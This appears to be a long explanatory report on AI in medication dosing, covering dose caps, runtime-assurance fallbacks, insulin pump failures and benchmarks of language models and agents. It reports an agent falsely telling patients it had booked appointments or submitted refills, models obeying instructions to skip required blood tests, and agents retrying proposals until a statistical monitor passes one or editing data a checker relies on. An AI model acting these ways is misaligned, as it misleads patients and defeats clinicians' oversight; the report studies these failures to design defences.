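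Two pharmacists scored the system's output for 30 past adult cases against the original consultations. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, summarizes the results. The calculation program was right every time. The parts that depended on the language model had a median score of 83 percent for clinical judgment and 58 percent for predictions of future drug levels, and they never gave usable advice on when to take the next blood sample. For five patients (17 percent), the recommended dose was above a preset safety threshold.

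Those five recommendations came from a system whose calculations were all correct. An exact calculation doesn't protect the patient if a language model then writes the recommendation and nothing checks it. A simple hard limit after the model's last step would have stopped all five. A required field for the sampling time would have exposed the missing advice, although it couldn't have supplied the right time. With only 30 cases, a system with an error rate of almost 10 percent could get the same perfect score by chance. The study also compared the system with pharmacists' recommendations, not with patient outcomes.

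*An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (2025) found a similar gap. In simulated conversations that asked for full calculations, the chatbot with verified calculators was 86.4 percent accurate, compared with 61.6 percent for a language model working alone. When the requests were in shorthand, the chatbot's accuracy fell to 79.2 percent. Presumably some of its errors arose when the model chose a calculator or copied numbers into it.

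The calculation can also be exact but give the wrong dose for the patient. Many hospitals use Bayesian dosing software, which starts from a model of how a typical patient clears the drug and adjusts it using a few blood measurements. The review *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* describes this as the best-supported use of AI in antibiotic safety. But it reports that these models perform quite differently across patient groups, and recommends that hospitals test them on their own patients before relying on them.

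### Proving that a dose stays below the limit

Some researchers want a neural network to choose the dose and a mathematical proof to keep it in bounds. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, did this for a simulated vancomycin controller. For a current drug level *c* and a dose *D*, they required that:

c + (highest rise caused by D) ≤ safe limit

Suppose the limit is 40 mg per liter, the current level is 15, and each 1,000 mg raises the peak by 20. The network may give at most 1,250 mg. If every dose meets this condition, the level never exceeds the limit, because it is still below the limit when the next dose is due and the same argument applies again. One program checked that the network meets the condition for every permitted input. A second program, a proof assistant, checked that the argument extends from one dose to an unlimited series.

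The guarantee is stronger than any number of successful tests, but it applies to a mathematical model of a patient. Sirman and colleagues treat the body as one well-mixed container with known rates of absorption and elimination, and they trained the network on synthetic data. If a real patient's kidneys fail during treatment, those rates no longer apply. The equations also assume an oral dose, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for serious infections.

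The proved property is also narrower than safe treatment. A controller that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it even if the infection killed the patient. Current guidelines recommend tracking total exposure over time because high exposure is associated with kidney damage, and a level held just below the ceiling all day could satisfy the property and still expose the patient to too much of the drug. Still, such a proof would be a useful addition to a hard limit, provided someone monitored whether each patient still fitted the model.

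### A simple controller in reserve

Doses that each fall within a single-dose limit can still do harm together. In *runtime assurance*, a complex controller runs until a monitor predicts that the system will leave the safe region, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. Engineers call the original form of this design *Simplex*. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the simpler controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety.

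Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which the complex controller was a human, a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The automatic back-up, which had a single maneuver, then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

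For the switch to come in time, the monitor has to look for the point of no return, which can come well before anything looks wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no braking can save it. Insulin has an equivalent, because a pump can stop adding insulin but can't take any back. Let *G* be glucose in mg/dL, *I* the units of insulin above the person's normal need that have yet to act, and *S* the fall in glucose per unit. If 70 is the lowest acceptable value, stopping the excess is enough only while:

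G − S × I ≥ 70

If *S* is 50, a person with a glucose of 120 and half a unit of insulin still to act is heading for 95 and is safe. With two units still to act, she is heading for 20, and only sugar or an emergency injection can help her. A monitor that used only the current reading would treat the two situations alike.

The delays also have to fit inside the remaining margin:

sensor delay + time between checks + switching time < time to the point of no return

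Suppose a software fault makes a pump deliver 1.7 units an hour too much, so that the margin shrinks by 85 mg/dL an hour. If 25 mg/dL remains, it will run out in about 18 minutes. The sensor delay is 10 minutes, the next check may be up to 5 minutes away, and switching to the back-up controller takes 1 minute. The response can therefore take 16 minutes, which is barely fast enough. The same monitor would be too slow for norepinephrine.

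A fast monitor can still fail if its prediction is wrong, and predictions usually get worse the further ahead they look. The monitor also has to survive whatever disables the main controller, so the two shouldn't share a battery or processor if engineers can avoid it.

Designers must also decide when the back-up should return control to the complex controller. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch back and forth between the two. A *latched* design keeps the back-up in charge until a separate condition holds, such as a steady rise in glucose or a check by a person. A latched pause also needs a time limit, as shown by the case of the man whose insulin drip stayed off for hours after heart surgery.

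A back-up controller can't protect people if false alarms lead them to switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by the F-16 system would probably lead pilots to turn it off, and people with insulin pumps can switch off automatic control too. The F-16 system's requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, an order that Hobbs and colleagues call critical to its acceptance. The designers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to set the automatic maneuver within the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a crash.

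### When the controller can try again

A monitor that judges each proposal by a statistical test has another weakness, one that matters especially for AI agents. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, point out that an agent can respond to a rejection by proposing something else. If a test wrongly accepts an unsafe action with probability *α*, and the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of *k* unsafe proposals is:

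1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If a safety test wrongly passes an unsafe dose 5 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 40 percent after ten attempts and 92 percent after fifty. Ordinary retries are enough to create this risk, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. If the test makes the same mistake every time, retries add no risk, but a designer can't count on that.

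Their solution is to work out the permitted actions first, without using anything the agent supplies, and reject all others. A fixed dose limit works this way, so the agent can't get past it by proposing a different excessive dose. The remaining statistical risk is that the system has misjudged the patient's condition. The agent must also have no other route to the pump. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds whichever model proposes the dose, so a hospital could replace the model without repeating the whole safety argument.

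Even then, small risks accumulate. A pump that adjusts its rate every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Wan and colleagues bound the total risk by adding up the risk of each decision, plus the risk that the fallback itself fails. Even if the fallback never failed, guaranteeing an annual risk below 1 in 1,000 this way would require a risk of about 1 in 100 million per decision, which no clinical trial could demonstrate. Adding up the risks is cautious, because errors often come in clusters.

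### How an automated insulin pump limits the damage

An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin, an algorithm and a pump. Every few minutes, the sensor estimates glucose, the algorithm predicts how it will change, and the pump adjusts its delivery rate. Most systems are *hybrid*, meaning the user still enters meals. *Basal* insulin is the steady supply the body needs between meals.

| Problem | Automatic response | What it leaves to the user |
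|---|---|---|
| Algorithm requests too much insulin | Cap on the delivery rate | Excess insulin below the cap |
| Glucose heading too low | Suspension of delivery | Insulin already in the body |
| Sensor signal lost | Return to a preset basal rate, with an alarm | Rising or falling glucose that the pump can't detect |
| Tube blocked | Alarm if the pump detects the blockage | A new tube or an injection |

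To see what a cap does, suppose a woman needs 0.8 units of basal insulin an hour, and one unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. A falsely high sensor makes the algorithm deliver 2.5 units an hour. After an hour, the excess insulin is enough to lower her glucose by:

(2.5 − 0.8) × 50 = 85 mg/dL

With a cap of 1.6 units an hour, the figure is:

(1.6 − 0.8) × 50 = 40 mg/dL

If her true glucose was 130, the uncapped error would eventually take it to 45, which is dangerously low. The capped one would take it to 90, which is normal.

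This sum leaves out time, since insulin under the skin acts over several hours and most of the fall would come after the hour ended. It also leaves out food, exercise, insulin from earlier doses, and the glucose her liver releases when her level drops. Her sensitivity to insulin could also change during the day.

The largest omission is how long the error lasts. Three hours at the capped rate would lower her glucose by 120 mg/dL, more than one hour at the uncapped rate would, so a pump also needs a limit on how long it can stay at the cap. The cap can also leave her with too little insulin. If she falls ill and needs 2.4 units an hour, she gets 0.8 units an hour less than she needs, and by the same arithmetic her glucose rises by 40 mg/dL every hour.

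A better algorithm can't always remove the need for a cap. Suppose two people's sensors both show 250 mg/dL, but one person's glucose is really 250 and the other's is 100. If everything else the pump can measure is the same, no algorithm can treat both correctly. Wan and colleagues prove a general version:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here *α* is the risk of permitting an unsafe action, *β* is the chance of withholding a useful one, and *δ* measures how different the data look in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If the data are identical, a pump that gives the needed insulin 95 percent of the time must also permit the dangerous dose at least 95 percent of the time. A finger-prick blood test helps because it supplies different data, and until someone does one, the dose cap limits the harm.

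The pump can respond better when the sensor signal disappears altogether, because it can detect the loss. It returns to the basal rate that the user and her doctor programmed, which is how ordinary pumps worked before automation. This is a Simplex design with an unusually well-tested back-up. But the preset rate isn't always safe. If the algorithm delivered a large dose just before the signal was lost, continuing basal insulin adds to it, and pausing delivery may be safer until the user has checked her glucose.

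### Trials, abandoned systems and recalls

In trials, automated insulin pumps have helped most with everyday glucose control. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 112 people to an automated system and 56 to a glucose sensor with their usual pump. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent in the automated group and stayed at 59 percent in the other group. Nobody had severe low blood sugar, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis.

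Following 112 people for six months gives only 56 person-years of data. No one had severe low blood sugar in that time, but the true rate could still be about 5 cases per 100 people a year. The trial is good evidence that automation improves blood sugar control, but it was too small to show how often rare faults injure someone. It also compared complete systems, so it can't show how much of the safety came from the caps and suspensions.

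*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) tested a more automated device that needs only the user's weight to start. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the previous months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent with the device and stayed at 7.7 percent with standard care. There were 17.7 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 with standard care. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't show that greater automation reduced severe lows.

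Outside trials, many early users stopped using automatic mode. *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* (Messer, Berget and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 children and young adults who started on the MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid system. Their use of automatic mode fell from about two thirds of the time in the first month to about half in the sixth. Within six months, 30 percent had stopped using it. They mostly blamed difficulty calibrating the sensor, the number of alarms, and the time it took to keep the system working.

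Some exits were safety features. The 670G left automatic mode if it spent too long at its highest or lowest delivery rate, or if the user didn't supply a requested blood test. Each exit put the person in a known, fairly safe state, but too many exits deprived the user of the benefit of automation. In the 2019 trial, which used a newer system with a sensor that needed no routine calibration, automatic control was active about 90 percent of the time. Better sensors probably made the fallback more acceptable by making it rarer, although trial participants also get more support than most users.

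Recalls show that many failures come from parts other than the algorithm. Medtronic began recalling MiniMed 600-series pumps in 2019 because a broken or missing ring could leave the insulin cartridge loose, so that the pump delivered too much or too little insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported 2,175 injuries and one death. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly. The extra communication between the app and the pump drained the pump's battery until delivery stopped. By mid-April of that year, the FDA had counted 224 injuries and no deaths.

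In November 2025, Abbott warned that some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could read too low for long periods, leading people to eat unneeded sugar or skip insulin. By mid-November, Abbott had reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. A cap on insulin does not protect against this error, because the danger is too little insulin.

These are counts of reports, so they don't establish that the fault caused each injury, and they don't give rates without the number of people exposed. They are still a good reason to treat the phone, the battery and the sensor as parts of the dosing system. A watchdog inside the Tandem app, for example, couldn't have protected users from a flat battery in the pump.

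### Rules for closed-loop dosing

The FDA now regulates some of these connections through a category for *interoperable automated glycemic controllers*, algorithms that can work with sensors and pumps from different makers. Under 21 CFR 862.1356, a manufacturer must provide clinical data from the intended users and test whether people can use the system correctly. It must also specify which sensors and pumps are good enough to connect, and secure the communication between them.

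The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and when it returns. If a pump receives an old command after reconnecting and carries it out again, the user could get a double dose. The device must also log critical events. The companies must agree in advance who investigates complaints, because otherwise the makers of the sensor, the algorithm and the pump could each blame the others.

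The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of *physiologic closed-loop controllers*, machines that measure something in the body and adjust a treatment in response, so it could apply to a blood pressure controller as well as an insulin pump. Developers have to consider how the body responds, what disturbs the measurement, and how the device switches to a *fallback mode* when it can't continue normally. Following the standard doesn't determine a safe dose or the right fallback, and those choices are harder for norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, than for insulin.

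### From insulin to open-ended tasks

Automated insulin delivery uses one drug and one main measurement, and its fallback is a method people used for decades before the algorithm existed. The user usually has hours to respond. Engineers can also express the danger as a number that a simple program can check. An agent that reads charts, writes to patients and changes prescriptions has a much less well-defined task. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which deals with agents that change cloud computing systems, draws a similar distinction between the formal limits that conventional safety controllers enforce and the judgment of whether an agent's proposed change makes sense, which remains probabilistic.

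A hospital can still separate the model that proposes an action from the program that decides whether to permit it. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies this separation to advice from language models in industrial plants, where an independent evaluator decides which proposals are acceptable. It doesn't claim the formal guarantees of a verified runtime controller, which depend on a proven fallback and a reliable description of the danger. A language model with a checker attached may lack both.

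Checks on single steps can also miss a failure of the whole task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime checks for vehicles concern immediate dangers such as collisions, rather than whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Similarly, a prescribing agent might cancel an old blood thinner, order a kidney test before starting a new one, and wait for the result. Every step could pass its check while the patient goes days without either drug. A checker would need a rule about the whole sequence, such as not canceling the old drug until the new one is ready.

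Agents also make it harder to keep the checker independent. An insulin algorithm can't rewrite the sensor's reading, but an agent with access to the medical record might be able to change the weight that the dose check relies on. Even an accidental error in that weight would make the wrong dose look right. Under the conditions Wan and colleagues set out, the checker should take its data from a source the agent can't edit, and the agent should have no second way to issue the order, such as a message to a pharmacist who assumes the order has passed the check.

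For prescribing, the most promising approach is to keep the agent's open-ended work separate from the final action. The agent could gather records and draft an explanation, while another program released only specified drugs within fixed dose ranges and sent everything else to a clinician. The last step would then work more like an insulin pump, but the system would lose much of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive. Even a perfect dose check would still approve a normal dose of a drug the patient should not have been given.

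## Tests of language models on doses and emergencies

The more often language models choose the wrong drug or dose, the more errors dose limits and other checks have to catch. Researchers usually measure this error rate by giving a model written patient cases and asking clinicians, or another model, to judge the answers. The results depend heavily on which cases the researchers choose and what they count as harm.

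### Intensive care cases in 2023

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) wrote eight intensive care cases with laboratory results, vital signs and current drugs. They showed each model one case with a good answer as an example, then asked for a full medication list for each of the other seven. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every list without knowing which model wrote it, and noted whether it contained any life-threatening recommendation.

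| Model | "Life-threatening" ratings, out of 49 | Lists that at least one pharmacist rated life-threatening, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 (16.3%) | 3 |
| Llama-2-70b | 14 (28.6%) | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 (38.8%) | 7 |
| Claude-2 | 28 (57.1%) | 7 |

These percentages are shares of ratings, not of regimens as Chase and colleagues describe them. Each model wrote only seven regimens, and seven pharmacists rated each one. The pharmacists often disagreed, since each decided independently what counted as life-threatening. Every GPT-3.5 regimen was rated life-threatening by at least one pharmacist, but on average by fewer than three of the seven.

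One of the errors is easy to work through. A patient had dangerously high pressure inside the skull, which doctors can lower with concentrated salt water because it draws fluid out of the brain. A model recommended 250 mL of 23.4 percent saline. The usual dose is 30 mL. Each milliliter contains 0.234 g of salt, so the two doses compare as follows:

Usual dose: 30 × 0.234 = 7.0 g of salt

Recommended dose: 250 × 0.234 = 58.5 g of salt

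An 80 kg man has about 48 liters of water in his body. By a simple estimate, the usual dose would raise his blood sodium by about 2.4 mmol/L, while the recommended dose would raise it by about 20 mmol/L, from a normal 140 to a dangerous 160.

Doctors often give 250 mL of a much weaker, 3 percent saline, which contains 7.5 g of salt, almost the same as the correct dose. The model may have combined that volume with the strength of the more concentrated product. A limit on volume alone would miss this error, because 250 mL is an ordinary amount of fluid. The limit has to apply to the grams of salt, or be set separately for each strength.

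Other errors suggested that the models were copying the chart instead of evaluating it. The models tended to continue whatever the patient was already taking, including a muscle relaxant for someone without muscle spasms, and copied a norepinephrine rate as a fixed number instead of tying it to a blood pressure target. GPT-4 added steroids for a patient in septic shock on one blood pressure drug but not for another patient who needed two. Chase and colleagues ran each case only once, so they can't say whether a model would have answered differently a second time.

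All four models are now obsolete. Newer ones do better in the 2026 tests, but those tests use different cases and scoring, so they don't measure how much models have improved at intensive care dosing.

### What the advice leaves out

A model can make an error of *commission*, which is a harmful recommendation like the saline, or an error of *omission*, which leaves out something the patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that counts both. It has 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten reworded versions of each. For each case, three physicians rated how much good or harm would come from each of a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated the action that way. A language model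 then compared each answer with the list, and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, most of them tested in May and June 2026. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

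Comparing a model with doing nothing is useful because a model that recommends nothing would look perfectly safe on a test that counts only harmful recommendations. It is also a low bar, since most patients would otherwise see a doctor.

The share of omissions may be somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues found that the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counseling or follow-up. But *IatroBench* (2026), a test of six models with a preregistered analysis plan, also found more harm from omission than from commission in every model whose scores it lists. It too used a language model for scoring. GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.09 for commission but 1.13 for omission, while DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro all scored about 0.86 for omission. Training a model to avoid dangerous statements may therefore fail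 to reduce omissions, the larger problem, or even make them worse.

Errors of commission, in which a model recommends something harmful, still matter. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure, and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended giving the next infusion more slowly and with protective drugs. GPT-5.5 canceled the dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist.

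The benchmark can understate dosing errors because it gives half credit for the right drug at a different dose or duration. A tenfold overdose could earn half credit unless the list for that case also names that dose as harmful. The overall score also counts a severe error as equal to only 24 mild ones, a weighting that Wu and colleagues chose because it gave stable rankings. Someone choosing a system for dosing should look at the rate of severe errors and ignore the overall rank.

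Wu and colleagues also found that having a model from a different company review an answer raised the overall score by 2.6 percentage points more than having a model review its own answer. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, and some combinations did worse than the best single model.

### Emergencies that don't look like emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians set the right answers from clinical guidelines.

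In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), the service rated the case as less urgent than it was and told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses were about only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. It seems to recognize textbook emergencies but miss those where the danger lies in how the patient is likely to get worse. For the asthma patient, its response mentioned rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

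Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the original instructions required a single-letter answer and banned follow-up questions, which isn't how people use chatbots. They ran one version of each of the 60 cases through six models other than ChatGPT Health. On the same four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17 percent of responses with the original format and in 50 percent when they could answer freely.

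Every one of those free answers told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the four-level scale can't distinguish from a visit within 48 hours, so the result may look worse than it is. Sixty percent of the free answers also made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report, as a doctor on the phone might. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

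The objection is a good reason not to quote 52 percent as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. But with the original format, the newer models still made eight errors, all on the asthma case without test results. That patient has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and an appointment later the same day may be too late.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that irrelevant information could stop a safeguard from working. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions, but it appeared in none when the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message. Blood tests have no bearing on suicide risk, so a fixed rule that ignored them would have been safer.

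### Agents that deal with patients directly

Triage tests score advice, but an agent can also request a refill or book an appointment. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as primary care assistants. Each model handled the same 1,200 conversations with simulated patients, using 15 software tools for tasks such as prescriptions and appointments. Two language models scored every conversation from 1 to 5 in six areas, with 3 as the pass mark. A conversation scored 1 for clinical safety if the model failed to recognize an emergency or invented patient data.

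The four best agents passed 97 to 99 percent of conversations on clinical safety. Vatanparvar and colleagues write that the worst agent, built on Qwen3-Next-80B, failed about one case in six, but their results table gives it a pass rate of 56 percent. The one-in-six figure may count only scores of 1. Either failure rate is too high for an agent that handles prescriptions.

The high pass rates call for some caution. They include many easy passes, because an agent received a 4 by default if a conversation gave it little chance to show its safety skills. The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also ranked first and second in the test. They weren't told which model they were scoring, but they may have favored answers that resembled their own. However, they were stricter than licensed clinicians, whose safety scores averaged almost a full point higher in a sample of 75 conversations. Vatanparvar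 and colleagues work for Amazon.

Triage was harder for every agent. Pass rates ranged from 32 to 88 percent, even though nearly all the agents handled obvious emergencies well.

### Why the answers go wrong

Missing facts caused most of the triage failures. The agents often processed a routine request, such as a refill, without asking about the patient's health. They did worse with patients who volunteered little. GPT-5.5's average triage score varied by 0.79 points depending on the patient's personality, with skeptical, stoic and terse patients among the hardest. This is a bad sign for software that renews prescriptions, because a refill request seems to need no questions.

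Better instructions may help. When Vatanparvar and colleagues wrote rules for clinical screening into an agent's instructions, its pass rates rose to nearly 99 percent in all six areas. But they had based the rules on failures in the same benchmark, so the agent would probably do worse on new kinds of cases.

*Unit and decimal errors* change the amount but leave everything else plausible. A model might confuse pounds with kilograms, or read 0.5 mg as 5 mg and give ten times the dose. The saline error is similar because the drug was right but the volume would have suited another strength. The benchmarks from Wu and colleagues and from Vatanparvar and colleagues don't report a separate rate for these errors, so readers can infer little about how often they happen from a good score on either.

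Tools that search the medical literature can *misread their sources*. The maker of OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, claims that almost two thirds of US physicians actively use it. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues, who asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment. It gave a dangerously high dose of a heart medication, and when asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that didn't apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from Wisconsin health librarians, says most research on such tools has overlooked errors in how they summarize their sources.

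These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Wu and colleagues found that clinical search tools made the fewest severe errors, but the examples don't contradict this because that benchmark didn't check citations. A tool can be better than others on average and still attach a real reference to a wrong dose, and a doctor who sees the reference may be less likely to check the dose.

Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to clinicians, compared dose answers from general AI models with those from its own new tool for verifying doses. According to Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, the company found that the general models made many errors and that its tool did better. Doximity has an interest in that result and could choose the questions, the rivals and the scoring, so the ranking shouldn't count for much until someone independent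 repeats the comparison. The finding that general models sometimes get doses wrong is more credible, since the Wisconsin and intensive care studies also found dose errors.

*Fabricated actions* are reports of things the agent never did. The Qwen3-Next-80B agent frequently told patients it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had not run any tool. Patients who believe a refill was submitted may not discover the problem until their drug runs out. The best agents never claimed to have finished a task when they had not used a tool, but some misreported the result, such as by giving July 2 for an appointment the tool had booked for July 3. Software can detect both errors by comparing the agent's message with the tool's log.

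Some tests give a model unsafe instructions to see whether it will put a user's orders ahead of the patient. Researchers at Mount Sinai told 20 models to, for example, skip recommended blood tests to save work, sometimes adding that the matter was urgent or that a supervisor had ordered it. The models chose among four responses, including obeying, keeping the recommended tests and asking a clinician. The cases were 501 variations on 50 written scenarios and 100 cases adapted from hospital discharge records. The study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. A Ukrainian news summary from UA.News, *Нагадування про безпеку знизили потенційно шкідливі вибори ШІ*, gives its main results.

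Across more than 10 million responses, the models made a potentially harmful choice 16.6 percent of the time without a safety reminder and 10.1 percent with one. The reminder reduced these choices in 19 of the 20 models. It is easy to add, so developers should include it, but about six in ten of the potentially harmful choices remained. If a drug requires a blood test, a program outside the model should block the prescription until there is a result.

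Milder pressure can also change a model's answers. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark such as a friend's reassurance that the problem was nothing serious, ChatGPT Health changed its answer in 13.3 percent of borderline cases, compared with 3.3 percent otherwise. Nearly all the answers stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable.

### From a test score to a patient

Written cases are tidier than medical records because someone has already chosen the facts that matter and put them in order, which is a large part of clinical work. Even Wu and colleagues, who started from real questions, added missing details to some cases so that the experts could agree on an answer. A real chart may contain two weights, a medication list from last year and forty pages of irrelevant notes. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients would get worse advice than in their test, because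 people leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask them questions. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on whether the chatbot does ask, which the agents in the Amazon test often failed to do.

The model may also have changed by the time anyone reads the results. Chase and colleagues tested their four models in late 2023 and published in November 2025. Ramaswamy and colleagues took only six weeks, but OpenAI could have updated ChatGPT Health in that time. Results also depend on the product as well as the model. Wu and colleagues got lower scores when they typed cases into several clinical products by hand than when they used an automated connection to the same systems, perhaps partly because they tested on different dates.

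Finally, a model's error does not necessarily injure a patient. In a hospital, the order for 250 mL of concentrated saline would have to get past a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Wu and colleagues say that their harm rates are not rates of real clinical events. Measuring how often people catch such errors takes experiments with people. A consumer who asks a chatbot about an asthma attack has no pharmacist to check the answer, so the same error rate is more dangerous for consumers.

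### Testing before release

A developer or hospital can't remove these limits, but it can design tests around them. The first step is to test the complete system, with its real instructions, tools, dose limits and answer format, because a score for the bare model may not carry over. Clinicians should define severe harm in advance and grade the dose separately from the choice of drug. Each known cause of failure then needs its own cases:

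| Cause | Test case | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | A vancomycin request without a recent kidney test | Ask for the test before giving a dose |
| Unit or decimal error | The same weight in pounds and in kilograms | The same dose both times |
| Misread source | A search result about a different group of patients | Don't base the dose on it |
| Fabricated action | A prescription tool that returns an error | Report that no prescription went out |
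| Unsafe instruction | A supervisor's order to skip a blood test | Keep the test or escalate |

The test set should have a much higher proportion of rare and difficult cases than ordinary practice does. These include patients with kidney failure, very low body weight or early signs of an emergency. Evaluators should report the results for each group separately. ChatGPT Health would have passed a test containing only strokes and anaphylaxis, and an average over all 60 cases would have partly hidden its problem with asthma.

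Pairs of cases that differ in one detail are especially useful. The answer should stay the same if the detail shouldn't matter, but the dose should change if the detail should matter, such as kidney function. The first kind of pair exposed the fault in the crisis banner. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested also did worse on reworded cases, even though physicians had confirmed that the right advice was unchanged.

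Testers also need to run each case repeatedly, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and a few runs can miss a rare error. If a model gives a dangerous dose for a particular patient in 5 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, testers have a 64 percent chance of seeing the error in 20 runs and a 95 percent chance in 60. Running every case 60 times may be too expensive, but a developer can reserve that many runs for the drugs with the least room for error.

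Repeated runs and reworded versions don't replace new patients, however, because the results for one case tend to resemble each other. If *n* is the total number of tests, *m* the number of versions of each case, and *ρ* the correlation between versions, from 0 to 1, the tests are worth roughly this many independent cases:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Wu and colleagues ran 1,100 tests, with 11 versions of each case, and report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between versions of the same case. By the design-effect formula, these tests provide only as much information as about 116 to 183 independent cases. The 64 emergency responses from ChatGPT Health came from two illnesses, so they provide far less information than 64 independent cases would.

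Wu and colleagues kept 70 percent of their test cases secret, then deliberately trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers to them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the secret ones. A developer who keeps adjusting a system to the same test will get a similar result without meaning to, so the final check before release should use cases that the development team has never seen.

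The whole set should be rerun after every update, as the Mount Sinai researchers recommend. An update can be a new model, new instructions, a new drug database or a change to a tool. Comparing averages can miss new errors. If the old version made 20 severe errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes 15, the new version may have fixed 12 old errors and introduced seven new ones, perhaps in patients for whom clinicians had learned to trust the system. A sensible rule is to hold the release until someone has examined every new severe error.

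An update can change how a model's stated confidence relates to its accuracy, so the developer has to retest any threshold for escalating a case to a human. Retesting doesn't work if the supplier can replace the model without notice, so a hospital should insist on a fixed version and keep it available until a new one has passed the tests.

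## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

Testing never removes every error, so an advisory system relies on a clinician to read its output and stop anything harmful. The escalation example assumed that a reviewer misses 30 percent of errors. In experiments, reviewers have missed from under a fifth to about four fifths of them.

### Three ways to miss an error

Automation bias affects a single decision. Once the machine has given an answer, the clinician stops looking for evidence against it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because nothing prompted them. For example, a doctor may accept a tenfold overdose, or overlook a drug interaction because the software didn't flag it. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make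 automation bias more likely.

People become less vigilant over many decisions, because it is hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. If dosing software makes one error in 700 orders and a pharmacist reviews 50 orders a day, an error will reach her about once every 14 working days. She could miss it even if she is very good at spotting wrong doses.

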